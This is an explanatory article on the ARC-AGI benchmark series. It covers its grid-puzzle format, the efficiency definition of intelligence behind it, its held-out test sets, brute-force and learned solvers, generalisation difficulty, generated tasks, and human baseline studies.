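# The ARC-AGI benchmark: task variety, difficulty, and training on generated tasks

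## What is an ARC-AGI task, and what is the benchmark meant to measure?

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. In the first two versions, each puzzle, or task, shows a few examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new case. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) introduced the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC-AGI-1 consists of coloured-grid puzzles, many of which people solve almost at once. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the grids but mostly uses tasks in which several rules interact or build on one another. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the grid puzzles with short games whose rules and goal the player has to discover by playing.

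The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, maintains the series and runs yearly competitions with cash prizes. Progress was slow for years and then very fast. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry solved 24.03% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

### A small task

The task below is invented and simpler than most in the benchmark, but it has the standard form. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background. Each of the first three columns shows a demonstration pair, with an input grid above its correct output grid. The last column shows a test input, and the solver has to supply its output.

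```
          Pair 1     Pair 2      Pair 3         Test

Input     0 3 0      2 0 0 2     0 4 4 0 1      6 0 0 8 0 6
          0 0 0      0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0
          0 0 0      0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0

Output    0 0 0      0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0      ?
          0 0 0      0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
          0 3 0      2 0 0 2     0 4 4 0 1
```

In every pair the grid has three rows, and the coloured cells in the top row of the input end up in the bottom row of the output, in the same columns. So the answer is:

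```
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
6 0 0 8 0 6
```

Nobody tells the solver the rule. A person will probably think of it as "the blocks fall to the floor". Rules about this simple are typical of the first version of the benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a single transformation, such as "objects fall down", solves most ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

Other descriptions fit the three pairs equally well, though. "Move every coloured cell down two rows" and "turn the grid upside down" both give the same outputs, and the same answer to the test input. The descriptions give different results only on grids unlike these. If the grid had a fourth row, a cell that moved down two rows would stop one row above the bottom. A coloured cell in the middle row of a three-row grid would stay where it was if the grid were turned upside down, but would end up in the bottom row if it fell.

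Real tasks follow the same layout, usually with larger grids. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell takes one of ten values, and a task has at least two demonstration pairs (the median is three) and one or more test inputs. The solver gets two attempts at each test input, down from three in 2019. The public repository of task files, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, still gives three in an outdated line, but gives two elsewhere on the same page.

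The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and fills in every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. If a task has several test inputs, the solver has to get all of them right. Some teams also track the percentage of correct cells, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, because it gives them more information during development. This percentage would make a bad official score because a solver can get most cells right without solving the task. In the example above, a completely black grid would have 15 of the 18 cells right. Under the exact-match rule, a solver is very unlikely to succeed by guessing. Even if it already knows the size of the output, there are 10<sup>18</sup> ways to fill 18 cells with ten colours.

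The choice of colours is arbitrary, and a solver must recognise this to complete some tasks. In a small example from ARC Prize's guide, each input is a two-by-two grid with one coloured cell, and the output has all four cells in that colour. The demonstrations use colours 1, 4 and 6, but the test input uses 8, so a solver that had tied the rule to the demonstrated colours could not apply it to the test input.

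### What a solver has to know already

Even the falling task takes some prior knowledge. The solver has to treat the 3 at the bottom as the same object that was at the top, and needs some notion of rows and of up and down. Chollet wanted to limit the tasks to knowledge of this kind, which he took from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge. According to the theory, human thinking builds on a few basic systems that appear very early in life. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) summarises the version by the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, which has four main systems, for objects, actions, numbers and space, and possibly a fifth for social partners.

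The list for ARC is close to that one:

- objectness, meaning that things hold together and persist;
- goal-directedness, meaning that some things act towards an end;
- numbers and counting;
- basic geometry and topology, such as symmetry, or whether one shape lies inside another.

Children have all of this by about the age of four. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, which makes the comparison between people and machines fairer, since neither should gain from having read more. But a model trained on most of the web still has that knowledge when it takes the test, and the designers can only try to make sure that it doesn't help. Chollet listed the choice of priors among the weak points of the first version, because psychologists may not understand Core Knowledge well enough and the tasks may not capture it well.

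### Intelligence as efficiency

Prior knowledge matters in the benchmark's design because of the definition of intelligence it is based on. AI researchers have usually measured progress by skill at a fixed task, such as playing Go. Chollet argued that skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by programming in good strategies (prior knowledge) or by training the system on enormous numbers of examples (experience). With no limit on either, a system can become arbitrarily good at the chosen task and remain useless at everything else.

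He instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. The paper's formula also accounts for how different the new situations are from that experience. Suppose two programs each solve 40 of 100 new puzzles, but one practised on 400 puzzles and the other on four million. Their skill is equal, but if they started with the same prior knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A third program, whose author typed in the rules of those 40 puzzles by hand, would have the same skill but hardly any intelligence. The Foundation's short version in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, "how quickly can you learn new skills?", works as a slogan but doesn't account for what the learner already had.

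*PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they find, applies this to a single task by treating the demonstration pairs as the experience and the rule the solver infers from them as the skill. In the falling task, the experience is three pairs of small grids, so a solver that uses them to reach the correct answer has acquired a skill from very little experience.

An ARC-AGI score is the percentage of tasks solved, which measures skill. It reflects efficiency only if prior knowledge and experience are controlled. Relying on Core Knowledge is meant to control for prior knowledge. The solver sees only a handful of pairs per task, but that limits its total experience only if it hasn't practised the same rule before, so the designers need every task to be new to the solver. Chollet and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* that reviewers compared that benchmark's candidate tasks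 side by side and flagged any two that a single program would probably solve. This removes duplicates within the benchmark, but a solver may still have met the same rules elsewhere.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficiency at acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. That objection to the definition seems modest, since a benchmark can be useful without measuring everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises a more serious objection. It argues that the approach is tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that it may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles. This objection applies to the test rather than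 the definition, which covers any skill. Chollet conceded much of it in 2019, when he wrote that nobody had yet established the test's validity, meaning whether success on it predicts success at anything else.

### How machines get their experience

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means giving it examples, comparing its output with the right answer, and slightly adjusting the weights to reduce the error, an enormous number of times. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, using much of what people have written online. To test a language model on ARC-AGI, testers write the grids as rows of digits, much as above, and have the model continue with the output grid.

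A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can use a task's demonstration pairs but isn't lastingly changed by them. Plain language models did badly on the first version of the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's guide, models such as GPT-4 scored below 5% when simply given the tasks. Making the models larger didn't help much. *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues, reports that developers scaled up such models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, but the best ARC-AGI-1 score by any method was still only about 34%. The ARC Prize Foundation's explanation in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is that these models can retrieve and blend patterns from their training data but can't handle a really new task, even an elementary one.

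Two techniques changed the picture, and both do extra work after the solver has received the task.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long working before it answers. In the working it can propose a rule, check it against the demonstration pairs, and try another if a pair doesn't fit. The amount of working varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 task that Chollet and colleagues cite in *ARC Prize 2025*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the solution in 96 tokens (fragments of words), while Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000. The first striking result came in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. The versions of o3 that OpenAI later released scored lower, with the medium setting reaching 53%.

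In test-time training, the software keeps adjusting the model's weights, using the demonstration pairs of the task that the system is about to answer. Three pairs are too few to train on, so teams make more from them. In the falling task, for example, recolouring the 3 in the first pair as a 5, or mirroring both grids of the third pair left to right, gives another pair that obeys the same rule. A team called the ARChitects used test-time training to solve 53.5% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024, and the winners of 2025 used it too.

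In both of those competition entries, test-time training came on top of a lot of earlier training. It can also stand alone. CompressARC, a very small network that Chollet and colleagues describe in *ARC Prize 2025*, starts every task with random weights and trains on that task and nothing else, for about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. That is a low score by current standards, but in Chollet's terms it is an unusually informative one, because the only examples the network ever had were the ones in the task. (What its designers built into the architecture is prior knowledge, and one would have to count that separately.)

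Training can also make a model overfit, which matters a great deal for benchmarks. An overfitted model has learned the particular features of its training examples and missed the general pattern behind them. For the falling task, the extreme case would be a lookup table with three entries, one per demonstration pair. It would reproduce all three outputs perfectly but have no output for the test input. Milder cases are harder to spot, because an overfitted model does well as long as its developers test it on material close to its training data. They often discover the problem only when other people start to use the model.

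### Public, semi-private and private tasks

The same thing can happen to a whole benchmark. If developers train on the test tasks, or keep adjusting a system until its score on them goes up, the score is no longer a good measure of how well the system handles new tasks. The usual remedy is to keep some tasks secret, and the Foundation does so at two levels.

| Set | Who sees the tasks | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
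|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | Anyone | 400 | 1,000 |
| Public evaluation | Anyone | 400 | 120 |
| Semi-private evaluation | Companies whose models take the test online | 100 | 120 |
| Private evaluation | Nobody outside the organisation | 100 | 120 |

The ARC-AGI-2 training set contains 1,000 tasks, some from ARC-AGI-1 and some new. This is the number in the repository, and Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* also counts 1,000 training tasks out of 1,360 in total. *ARC Prize 2025*, the Foundation's own technical report, incorrectly lists 400 training tasks carried over from ARC-AGI-1.

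The public training tasks, which vary a lot in difficulty, are there to learn from. They show the format and together require all the Core Knowledge that the other sets need. The public evaluation tasks let researchers check a system before they submit it. This check is reliable only if the system hasn't been fitted to those tasks, so ARC Prize warns researchers against looking at them during development and against repeatedly changing a program in response to its score on them.

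The organisers keep a separate semi-private set for testing commercial models such as GPT and Claude. These models run on their makers' computers, so anyone testing them has to send the tasks there over the internet, and the organisers can't be certain where the tasks go afterwards. They accept some risk of a leak so that they can test these models. The private set avoids this risk because competitors upload a complete system to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, where it runs without an internet connection. Favole and colleagues report that in the 2026 contest a system had 12 hours and at most four mid-range graphics processors for 120 tasks. These conditions rule out the big commercial models, which is one reason the scores on the two hidden sets come from quite different kinds of system.

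Even a private test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks. The organisers used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in every major competition from 2020 to 2024, and Chollet and colleagues estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that about 10,000 scores were given out on them. If a team adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns and its score goes up by one point, it learns that one of the hidden tasks probably involves symmetry. Over thousands of submissions, entrants can tune their programs to those 100 tasks in particular.

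ARC-AGI-1 had another defect that made overfitting hard to detect. Its public evaluation tasks were generally easier than its private ones, so a lower score on the private set could result from overfitting or from harder tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers used human test results to match the difficulty of the three evaluation sets, to within one percentage point of average human accuracy. If a system does much better on the public evaluation set than on the hidden ones, the most likely explanation is that the system or its developers had already seen the public tasks.

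That comparison catches memorised tasks, but it is much less useful for detecting practice on similar ones, which would raise the public and hidden scores together. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with reasoning models, by accident or on purpose, because the hidden tasks resemble the public ones so closely. A model trained on thousands of generated puzzles in which things fall, slide or stack would find the falling task above much easier than a solver with three pairs of grids and Core Knowledge would, even if the task had been kept secret and the model had never seen it.

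## Does a wide variety of tasks make a benchmark hard?

The designers of ARC-AGI have relied on variety from the start. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues list as a defining characteristic of the benchmark that every task is unique, so that nobody can prepare for any of them in advance. This reasoning is partly right, since a student can memorise the answers to an exam that repeats last year's questions but has to think when every question is of a new kind. Still, endless different tasks don't necessarily make a test hard for every system that relies on practice.

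The number of different problems in a test is a poor guide to how hard the test is. Ten-digit addition is easy, even though it has an enormous number of possible problems. Factoring large numbers is a single kind of problem, but even one example can be infeasible to solve.

### Addition and factoring

There are 10<sup>10</sup> whole numbers with at most ten digits, so there are 10<sup>20</sup> ways to pick two of them to add. A computer writing out the answers at a billion per second would need about 3,200 years. But the method children learn, adding each column from the right and carrying, works for every pair and fits into a very small program. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI agent for research, reports that the agent designed a neural network with five adjustable numbers to do this addition, in one run that took eight minutes and cost $1.05. The network got all 10,010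 of its test additions right.

Almost every problem in such a test would be new to the solver, but that would not make the problems any harder for a solver that knew the method.

In factoring, the solver gets the product of two large prime numbers and has to recover the primes. The instructions fit in a sentence, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to set a new record in September 2026 by factoring a 270-digit number. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), this was achieved by coordinating computing capacity, without a new algorithm. (The rumours in the title, about a much faster method, were still unconfirmed at the end of November.) Ivezic describes RSA-2048, a 617-digit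 number that has been public for more than twenty years, as still out of reach for ordinary computers. A benchmark consisting of this one number would have no variety and no secrecy, and so far nobody would have passed it.

Factoring also has a short solution, in a sense, which is to try every possible divisor in turn. This method is easy to find but infeasible to run on the 270-digit number, because it could mean trying about 10<sup>135</sup> divisors. With most of ARC-AGI's grid tasks, the hard part is instead finding the rule, which a computer can then apply in a fraction of a second. How hard the rule is to find depends on how many candidate rules there are and how well the solver chooses among them.

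### How many rules can a computer try?

Suppose every rule in a benchmark is a sequence of basic grid operations, called primitives, such as "rotate" or "recolour", and there are 100 primitives to choose from. There are then 100 one-step programs, 100 × 100 = 10,000 two-step programs and 1,000,000 three-step programs, or 1,010,100 in total. Each further step multiplies the total by about 100. The last column assumes a computer that can test 100,000 programs per second against the demonstration pairs.

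| Longest sequence | Number of programs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 | 0.001 seconds |
| 2 steps | 10,100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 steps | 1,010,100 | 10 seconds |
| 4 steps | 101,010,100 | 17 minutes |
| 5 steps | 10,101,010,100 | 28 hours |
| 6 steps | 1,010,101,010,100 | 117 days |

(Many of these programs do the same thing. Mirroring a grid twice, for example, leaves it as it was. So the number of different rules is smaller than the number of programs.)

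A million possible programs are too many to memorise, since a solver that had stored 400 of them would have covered only 0.04%. But a computer that had never seen a task could try all of them in ten seconds. Longer programs do stop this kind of blind search. In the 2026 contest, a system had 12 hours for 120 tasks, or six minutes each, so at that speed it would have run out of time partway through the four-step programs.

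Varied tasks don't necessarily stop a solver that can identify which primitives to try first. In the falling task from the previous section, each output grid has the same height and width as its input, and the same number of cells of each colour. A solver that detects this can discard cropping, enlarging and recolouring before it starts to search. It can also discard quarter turns, because the grids in the second pair have three rows and four columns, and a quarter turn would swap those numbers.

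Suppose that clues of this sort, together with experience of other tasks, let a solver narrow the choice to ten primitives at each step. That leaves 1,111,110 sequences of up to six steps, which the computer can try in 11 seconds. The search succeeds only if the right primitive is on the shortlist at every step. If it is there 90% of the time at each step, the search will include the full sequence for 53% of six-step tasks (0.9⁶). Blind search would need up to four months for each of those tasks.

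Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, built such a solver by adapting a system called DreamCoder to ARC-AGI-1. DreamCoder alternates between writing programs to solve tasks and learning from the results. When learning, it trains a neural network to steer later searches towards promising programs, and it also extends its own language with what it has learned. Extending the language can save as much time as training the network. If ten useful three-step sequences became primitives, a six-step program made from two of them would shrink to two steps, and with 110 primitives there are only 12,210 programs of up to two steps. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's version solved three times as many tasks as an earlier adaptation of DreamCoder.

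A solver needs to know the primitives and have a fair idea of when each is useful, and it can learn both from tasks that share no rules with the test. Keeping the test tasks secret and different from one another protects against memorisation but does little against such preparation.

### The brute-force searches of 2020

The first large ARC contest tested blind search. It ran on Kaggle in 2020 and drew 913 teams. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, who competes as Icecuber, solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that used no machine learning. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe how it worked. Wind wrote 142 grid functions by hand. For each task, his program applied them to the input grids in sequences of up to four, producing up to ten million candidate grids. It then combined these candidates to match the demonstration outputs as closely as possible.

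Wind himself wrote, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (quoted in Ferré, 2021, *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*).

Wind's program often found a sequence that fitted the demonstration pairs for the wrong reason. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) reports a test on 31 tasks about moving objects. The program reproduced all the demonstration outputs in 21 of them but got the test output right in only 15. On the tasks it solved, it took an average of 2.2 million search steps to find the answer, whereas a person who sees blocks fall to the floor needs no such search.

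Still, the search solved a fifth of the hidden tasks, and other teams' searches solved different ones. When announcing the 2024 winners, ARC Prize (2024) stated that 49% of the private tasks had each been solved by at least one team in 2020, and that all these teams had used some variant of brute-force search. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues slightly more cautiously call such searches the "dominant" technique, and conclude that a method that needs no efficient abstract reasoning may be able to solve nearly half the tasks.

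The 49% pools the successes of hundreds of teams, each with several guesses per test input, and no single program achieved that score. A task counts even if only one team got it right, by luck. The figure shows how many tasks at least one of these searches could solve, which doesn't mean that one search could have solved half the benchmark. It is still a striking result for a set of hand-made tasks that were all supposed to be different.

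The likely explanation is that most of the rules were short. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches to the benchmark in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and report that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps. The number of sequences in the table above grows very quickly with length, but a benchmark benefits only if its tasks use the longer ones.

Wind's choice of functions mattered too. *MADIL* (2025) presents a more selective search, which looks for the description of a task that compresses its grids the most. It found solutions with as many as 46 elements, far beyond the three or four steps that brute-force searches manage, though the two counts aren't directly comparable because one of Wind's functions can do the work of many small elements. But *MADIL*'s program solved only 59 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, while Wind's, with a less selective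 search but better primitives, solved 117.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports tests of the two top programs of 2020 on new tasks and doubts that such searches would come close to human performance, even with many more operations. Results on ARC-AGI-2 support that view. According to Chollet and colleagues, Wind's program solved 17% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but 1.6%, or about two, of those in ARC-AGI-2.

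The two sets are about the same size, so the number of tasks can't explain the drop. The designers had written tasks with more objects and more interacting rules. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that they had also removed or redesigned tasks that brute force could solve. They tried to make each task more unusual too, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of variety. Together, these changes stopped blind search, but the best contest entry of 2026 still solved over 90% of the hidden tasks.

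### Generalisation difficulty

In 2019, Chollet proposed a more precise measure of difficulty than the number of tasks, which he called generalisation difficulty. It measures how much a solver still has to find out after it has learned everything the training material requires.

The definition uses the length of programs. Write H(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and H(*x* | *y*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when it can use *y* for free. Then:

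generalisation difficulty = H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution)

The test solution is the shortest program that reaches the required score on the test tasks. The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training tasks. The result lies between 0 and 1. If the training solution already works on the test, nothing is left to add and the difficulty is 0. If it is no help at all, the difficulty is 1. (Chollet's prose introduces the ratio as the fraction that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the fraction that it leaves unexplained.)

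In the falling task, the shortest program that fits the three pairs might be "turn the grid upside down", which also solves the test input, so the difficulty is 0. If the test grid had a coloured cell in its middle row, a solver would have to replace that program with one that makes things fall. The difficulty would then be well above 0, even though the test would still be one small grid.

Chollet extends the measure to whole sets of tasks, and adding tasks to a set need not raise it. Suppose that, for the benchmark with 100 primitives, it takes 20,000 bits to write down the primitives and 2,000 bits to write a search procedure that reads a task's demonstration pairs and finds a sequence of primitives that fits them. Together they make a solver of 22,000 bits. If this is also the shortest program that solves the training tasks, and the sequences it finds are the intended ones, then it also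 solves test tasks built from the same primitives unchanged, so the difficulty is about 0 whether the test has a hundred tasks or a million.

To raise the difficulty, the designers have to add something that the solver lacks. A task that required a 101st primitive might add 200 bits to the solution, for a difficulty of 200/22,200, or about 0.9%. Adding one such task would raise the difficulty more than adding a million new combinations of the old primitives.

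More variety among the *training* tasks can even make the test easier, because it favours general methods over memorised answers. Instead of the search procedure, a solver could store one recipe per training task. A three-step recipe takes about 20 bits, since picking one of 100 primitives takes just under 7. With 50 training tasks, the recipes take about 1,000 bits, less than the 2,000-bit search procedure, so the shortest training solution is a list of recipes. That list is useless for new tasks, so the solver still needs the search procedure for the test, and the difficulty is about 9%. With 400 training tasks, the recipes would take 8,000 bits, so the search procedure becomes the shorter solution and the difficulty falls to about 0. These numbers are invented and leave out some details, such as how the solver recognises each task, but the direction seems right.

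The measure counts the length of a program but ignores how long the program takes to run. If the test tasks used six steps where the training tasks used three, the same 22,000-bit solver would eventually solve them, taking up to 117 days for each, so their generalisation difficulty would be 0. Factoring also has a generalisation difficulty of 0, because a program that tries every divisor works on small numbers and, with unlimited time, on RSA-2048. Chollet mentions computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that one could add to the definition. Without them, the formula covers tests that are hard because there is something new to find out, but not tests that are hard because there is too much to compute.

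Chollet also gives a version of generalisation difficulty that takes into account what the developer built into the system before training. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search* reports that Wind wrote his functions after solving 200 ARC tasks by hand, so his program contained much of what it needed before it ran on a hidden task. The same hidden tasks would have had a much higher generalisation difficulty for a program whose only functions were "rotate" and "recolour".

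These quantities are hard to measure because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary output. Chollet listed the lack of any estimate of them for ARC among the benchmark's weaknesses.

### Tasks from a master program

In 2019, Chollet rejected the easiest way to get a huge variety of tasks, which is to write one program that generates them all. He argued that "merely reverse-engineering the generative program shared across tasks" would then be enough to solve the whole test. He also thought this program would probably be simple, since the test's developer had to write it. Writing tasks by hand would make them more diverse and reduce the risk of an unforeseen shortcut. Chollet did not rule out generators entirely, though. He wrote that ARC tasks are "in majority not programmatically generated".

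Researchers have run into both problems with computer-generated versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing, and picks the missing picture from a list. RAVEN, a generated set from 2019, has 70,000 of these puzzles. But its generator uses only four kinds of rule, such as "stays the same along the row" or "grows by a fixed step". It applies them to five attributes, such as shape, size and colour, so a solver with those rules built in has few possibilities to check.

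RAVEN also had a shortcut that let a solver ignore the grid. The generator made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large dark triangle, the wrong ones might include a small dark triangle, a large pale triangle and a large dark square. Most of the eight answers will be large, most will be dark and most will be triangles, so a solver can find the right one by choosing the most common size, shade and shape. This is why neural networks that saw only the eight answers did well on RAVEN.

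Other researchers replied with a corrected set, I-RAVEN, which spreads the changes evenly so that the right values are no more common than the wrong ones. Networks that see only the answer choices score at about chance on it. ARC-AGI avoids this flaw because the solver has to draw the output instead of choosing it from a list. But balancing the answer choices didn't add any rules to the generator, so Chollet's main objection still applies to I-RAVEN.

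That objection is too strong as he stated it. Knowing how someone made a problem isn't always enough to solve it. Anyone can make a factoring problem by multiplying two large primes, but knowing this doesn't help anyone factor RSA-2048. For grid tasks, a solver that had the generator would still have to work out which of its rules produced a given task. That search would take ten seconds with a million rules, but far longer with a trillion.

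A known generator is dangerous because it also supplies practice tasks. Anyone who has it can produce as many tasks as they like, each with its correct answer and the rule behind it, and train a system to recognise which rules to try first. The reverse-engineered generator doesn't have to be exact, as long as its tasks use similar primitives in similar ways. Chollet made a similar point elsewhere in the same paper, recommending that benchmarks avoid tasks "for which new data can be generated at will". He believed that ARC tasks weren't suited to being generated this way. A later project, RE-ARC, tested that assumption by writing generators for the public training tasks.

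He did consider generated tasks acceptable under other conditions. He proposed a "teacher" program that would keep learning and inventing tasks that were new and challenging for the system it was testing. So that it wouldn't run out of new tasks, the teacher would draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world. Unlike a master program, it would have no fixed set of rules to reverse-engineer.

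### Do human authors have habits?

A person who writes hundreds of puzzles also works somewhat like a generator, reusing favourite ideas in new combinations and leaving out whatever doesn't come to mind. Chollet admitted in 2019 that there might be "some amount of conceptual overlap across many tasks", and Vahdati and colleagues say that solvers could exploit several features of ARC-AGI-1, including statistical regularities in the types of transformation.

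Wind's result supports the same conclusion. He based his functions on public tasks, and they solved a fifth of the private ones, so the two sets must have many ingredients in common. Some of this overlap is by design, since both sets draw on the same Core Knowledge, so it doesn't prove that the author's personal habits were responsible. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare hidden tasks by the same author with tasks that other people had written from the same list.

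Whoever writes the tasks, ordinary people must also be able to solve them. People look at the grids and try a handful of ideas rather than run through a million sequences of operations, so the designers throw out any rule that nobody would think of. The remaining tasks probably come from the rules that occur to people fairly early, a much smaller set than all the possible combinations of operations. A learner that had picked up which rules those are would have a shortlist that makes long sequences searchable.

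Hand-made tasks are still harder to anticipate than the output of a master program, because nobody can write down an author's habits in a few hundred lines of code and then list every puzzle the author might produce. But a rough statistical model of those habits can be enough for a learner, and each public task adds to that model.

### The novelty test for ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, the designers required every new game, or environment, to be unlike existing video games and the environments they had already made. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they tried to measure how different two environments were by asking whether one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs put end to end. If so, the environments were probably too alike.

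This practical test is similar to generalisation difficulty, because both use program length to measure how much two problems have in common. Suppose the shortest solution to each of two games is 1,000 characters long. The two solutions total 2,000 characters, so the games fail the test if a single program of 1,000 characters or fewer can solve both.

That turns out to be a very lenient threshold. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either. With two solutions of 1,000 characters, the joint program can reach the limit only if the second game adds practically nothing to the first. With solutions of 1,500 and 500 characters, the joint program needs at least 1,500 and the pair can never fail, even if the smaller game is a part of the larger one. (Real programs are rarely the shortest possible, so in practice the test may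 catch a few more pairs. A programmer who combines two long-winded solutions will often find ways to tidy up both.)

Now suppose the two 1,000-character solutions have 800 characters in common. The joint program needs those 800 plus 200 for each game, or 1,200 in total. That is 40% shorter than the two separate programs combined, so the designers would accept the pair as different enough. But a solver that had mastered the first game would already have four-fifths of what it needed for the second, so the generalisation difficulty would be only 0.2.

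Comparing environments two at a time can also miss a new game whose mechanics all come from earlier games. For example, a new game might have four mechanics that each take 250 characters to handle, each taken from a different earlier game with a 1,000-character solution. Solving the new game and any one of the earlier games together would save only 250 of the 2,000 characters needed to solve them separately, or 12.5%, so the new game would pass easily. But a player who had learned all four mechanics would only have to work out how they fit together.

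## What makes an ARC-AGI task hard for people and for machines?

The length of the program that solves a task is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a person. People can see at once which of two shapes is inside the other, though checking this takes a fair amount of code, and they can miss a rule that takes one line to write. Researchers have to test people to find out which tasks they can solve, and two large studies have done so for the grid tasks.

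### How well do people do?

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and most were given five random tasks with three attempts at each. On average, ten to twelve people tried each task.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person. Participants earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task they solved.

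| Tasks | Average success | Tasks that somebody solved |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 public training | 72.6% in two attempts, 76.2% in three | 98.8% (at least one person) |
| ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | 60.2% in two attempts, 64.2% in three | 98.8% (at least one person) |
| ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets | 66% of test inputs, or 75% averaged by task | 100% (at least two people) |

(The two averages for ARC-AGI-2 probably differ because of weighting. If two people try one task and both solve it, while ten people try another and five solve it, the average of the two tasks is 75%, but only 7 of the 12 attempts succeeded, or 58%.)

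As the last column shows, the Foundation can say that people solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, even though the average participant failed about a third of the time, because the designers dropped any task that fewer than two people had solved. A task that eight out of ten people failed could still be included.

The 100% human figure combines many people's results, as does the 49% for the 2020 contest, which counted a task if any of the hundreds of teams had solved it. A single AI system's score is more comparable with the average person's. Vahdati and colleagues still draw the human baseline at 100% in their charts and give the individual averages in the captions. They also report that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which is below that baseline but above the average participant's score.

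The averages depend a lot on who takes part and why. LeGris and colleagues describe theirs as what a Mechanical Turk worker will typically do at the given rate of pay. About a quarter of the people who started on the evaluation tasks dropped out before the end. The average was 64.2%, but it would have been 55.9% if they had failed everything they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved it all. LeGris and colleagues therefore distinguish performance (how people did) from competence (what people are capable of). *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) applies the same distinction to reasoning models.

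These accuracy figures can't show that ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people than ARC-AGI-1, because the two studies used different participants, pay and selection of tasks. Solving times might seem a better guide. *ARC-AGI-3* gives averages of about 30 seconds per task for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2, but the published studies don't support a tenfold difference:

- In *H-ARC*, people took an average of 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the training tasks and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation tasks. Much of this went on drawing the answer. Thinking time, which LeGris and colleagues estimated from the longer pauses in successful attempts, was 66 seconds and 97 seconds.
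- In the ARC-AGI-2 study, the average time to complete a task was 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds.

Chollet and colleagues make the more modest and more plausible claim that people solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly but need some deliberate thought for every ARC-AGI-2 task.

Grid size seems to matter little for people. Correct outputs average 235 cells in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 136 in the training set, but LeGris and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.02) between output size and people's success within the evaluation set. They suspect that the harder tasks use operations that people are slower to think of, such as overlaying one section of the grid on another and combining them cell by cell.

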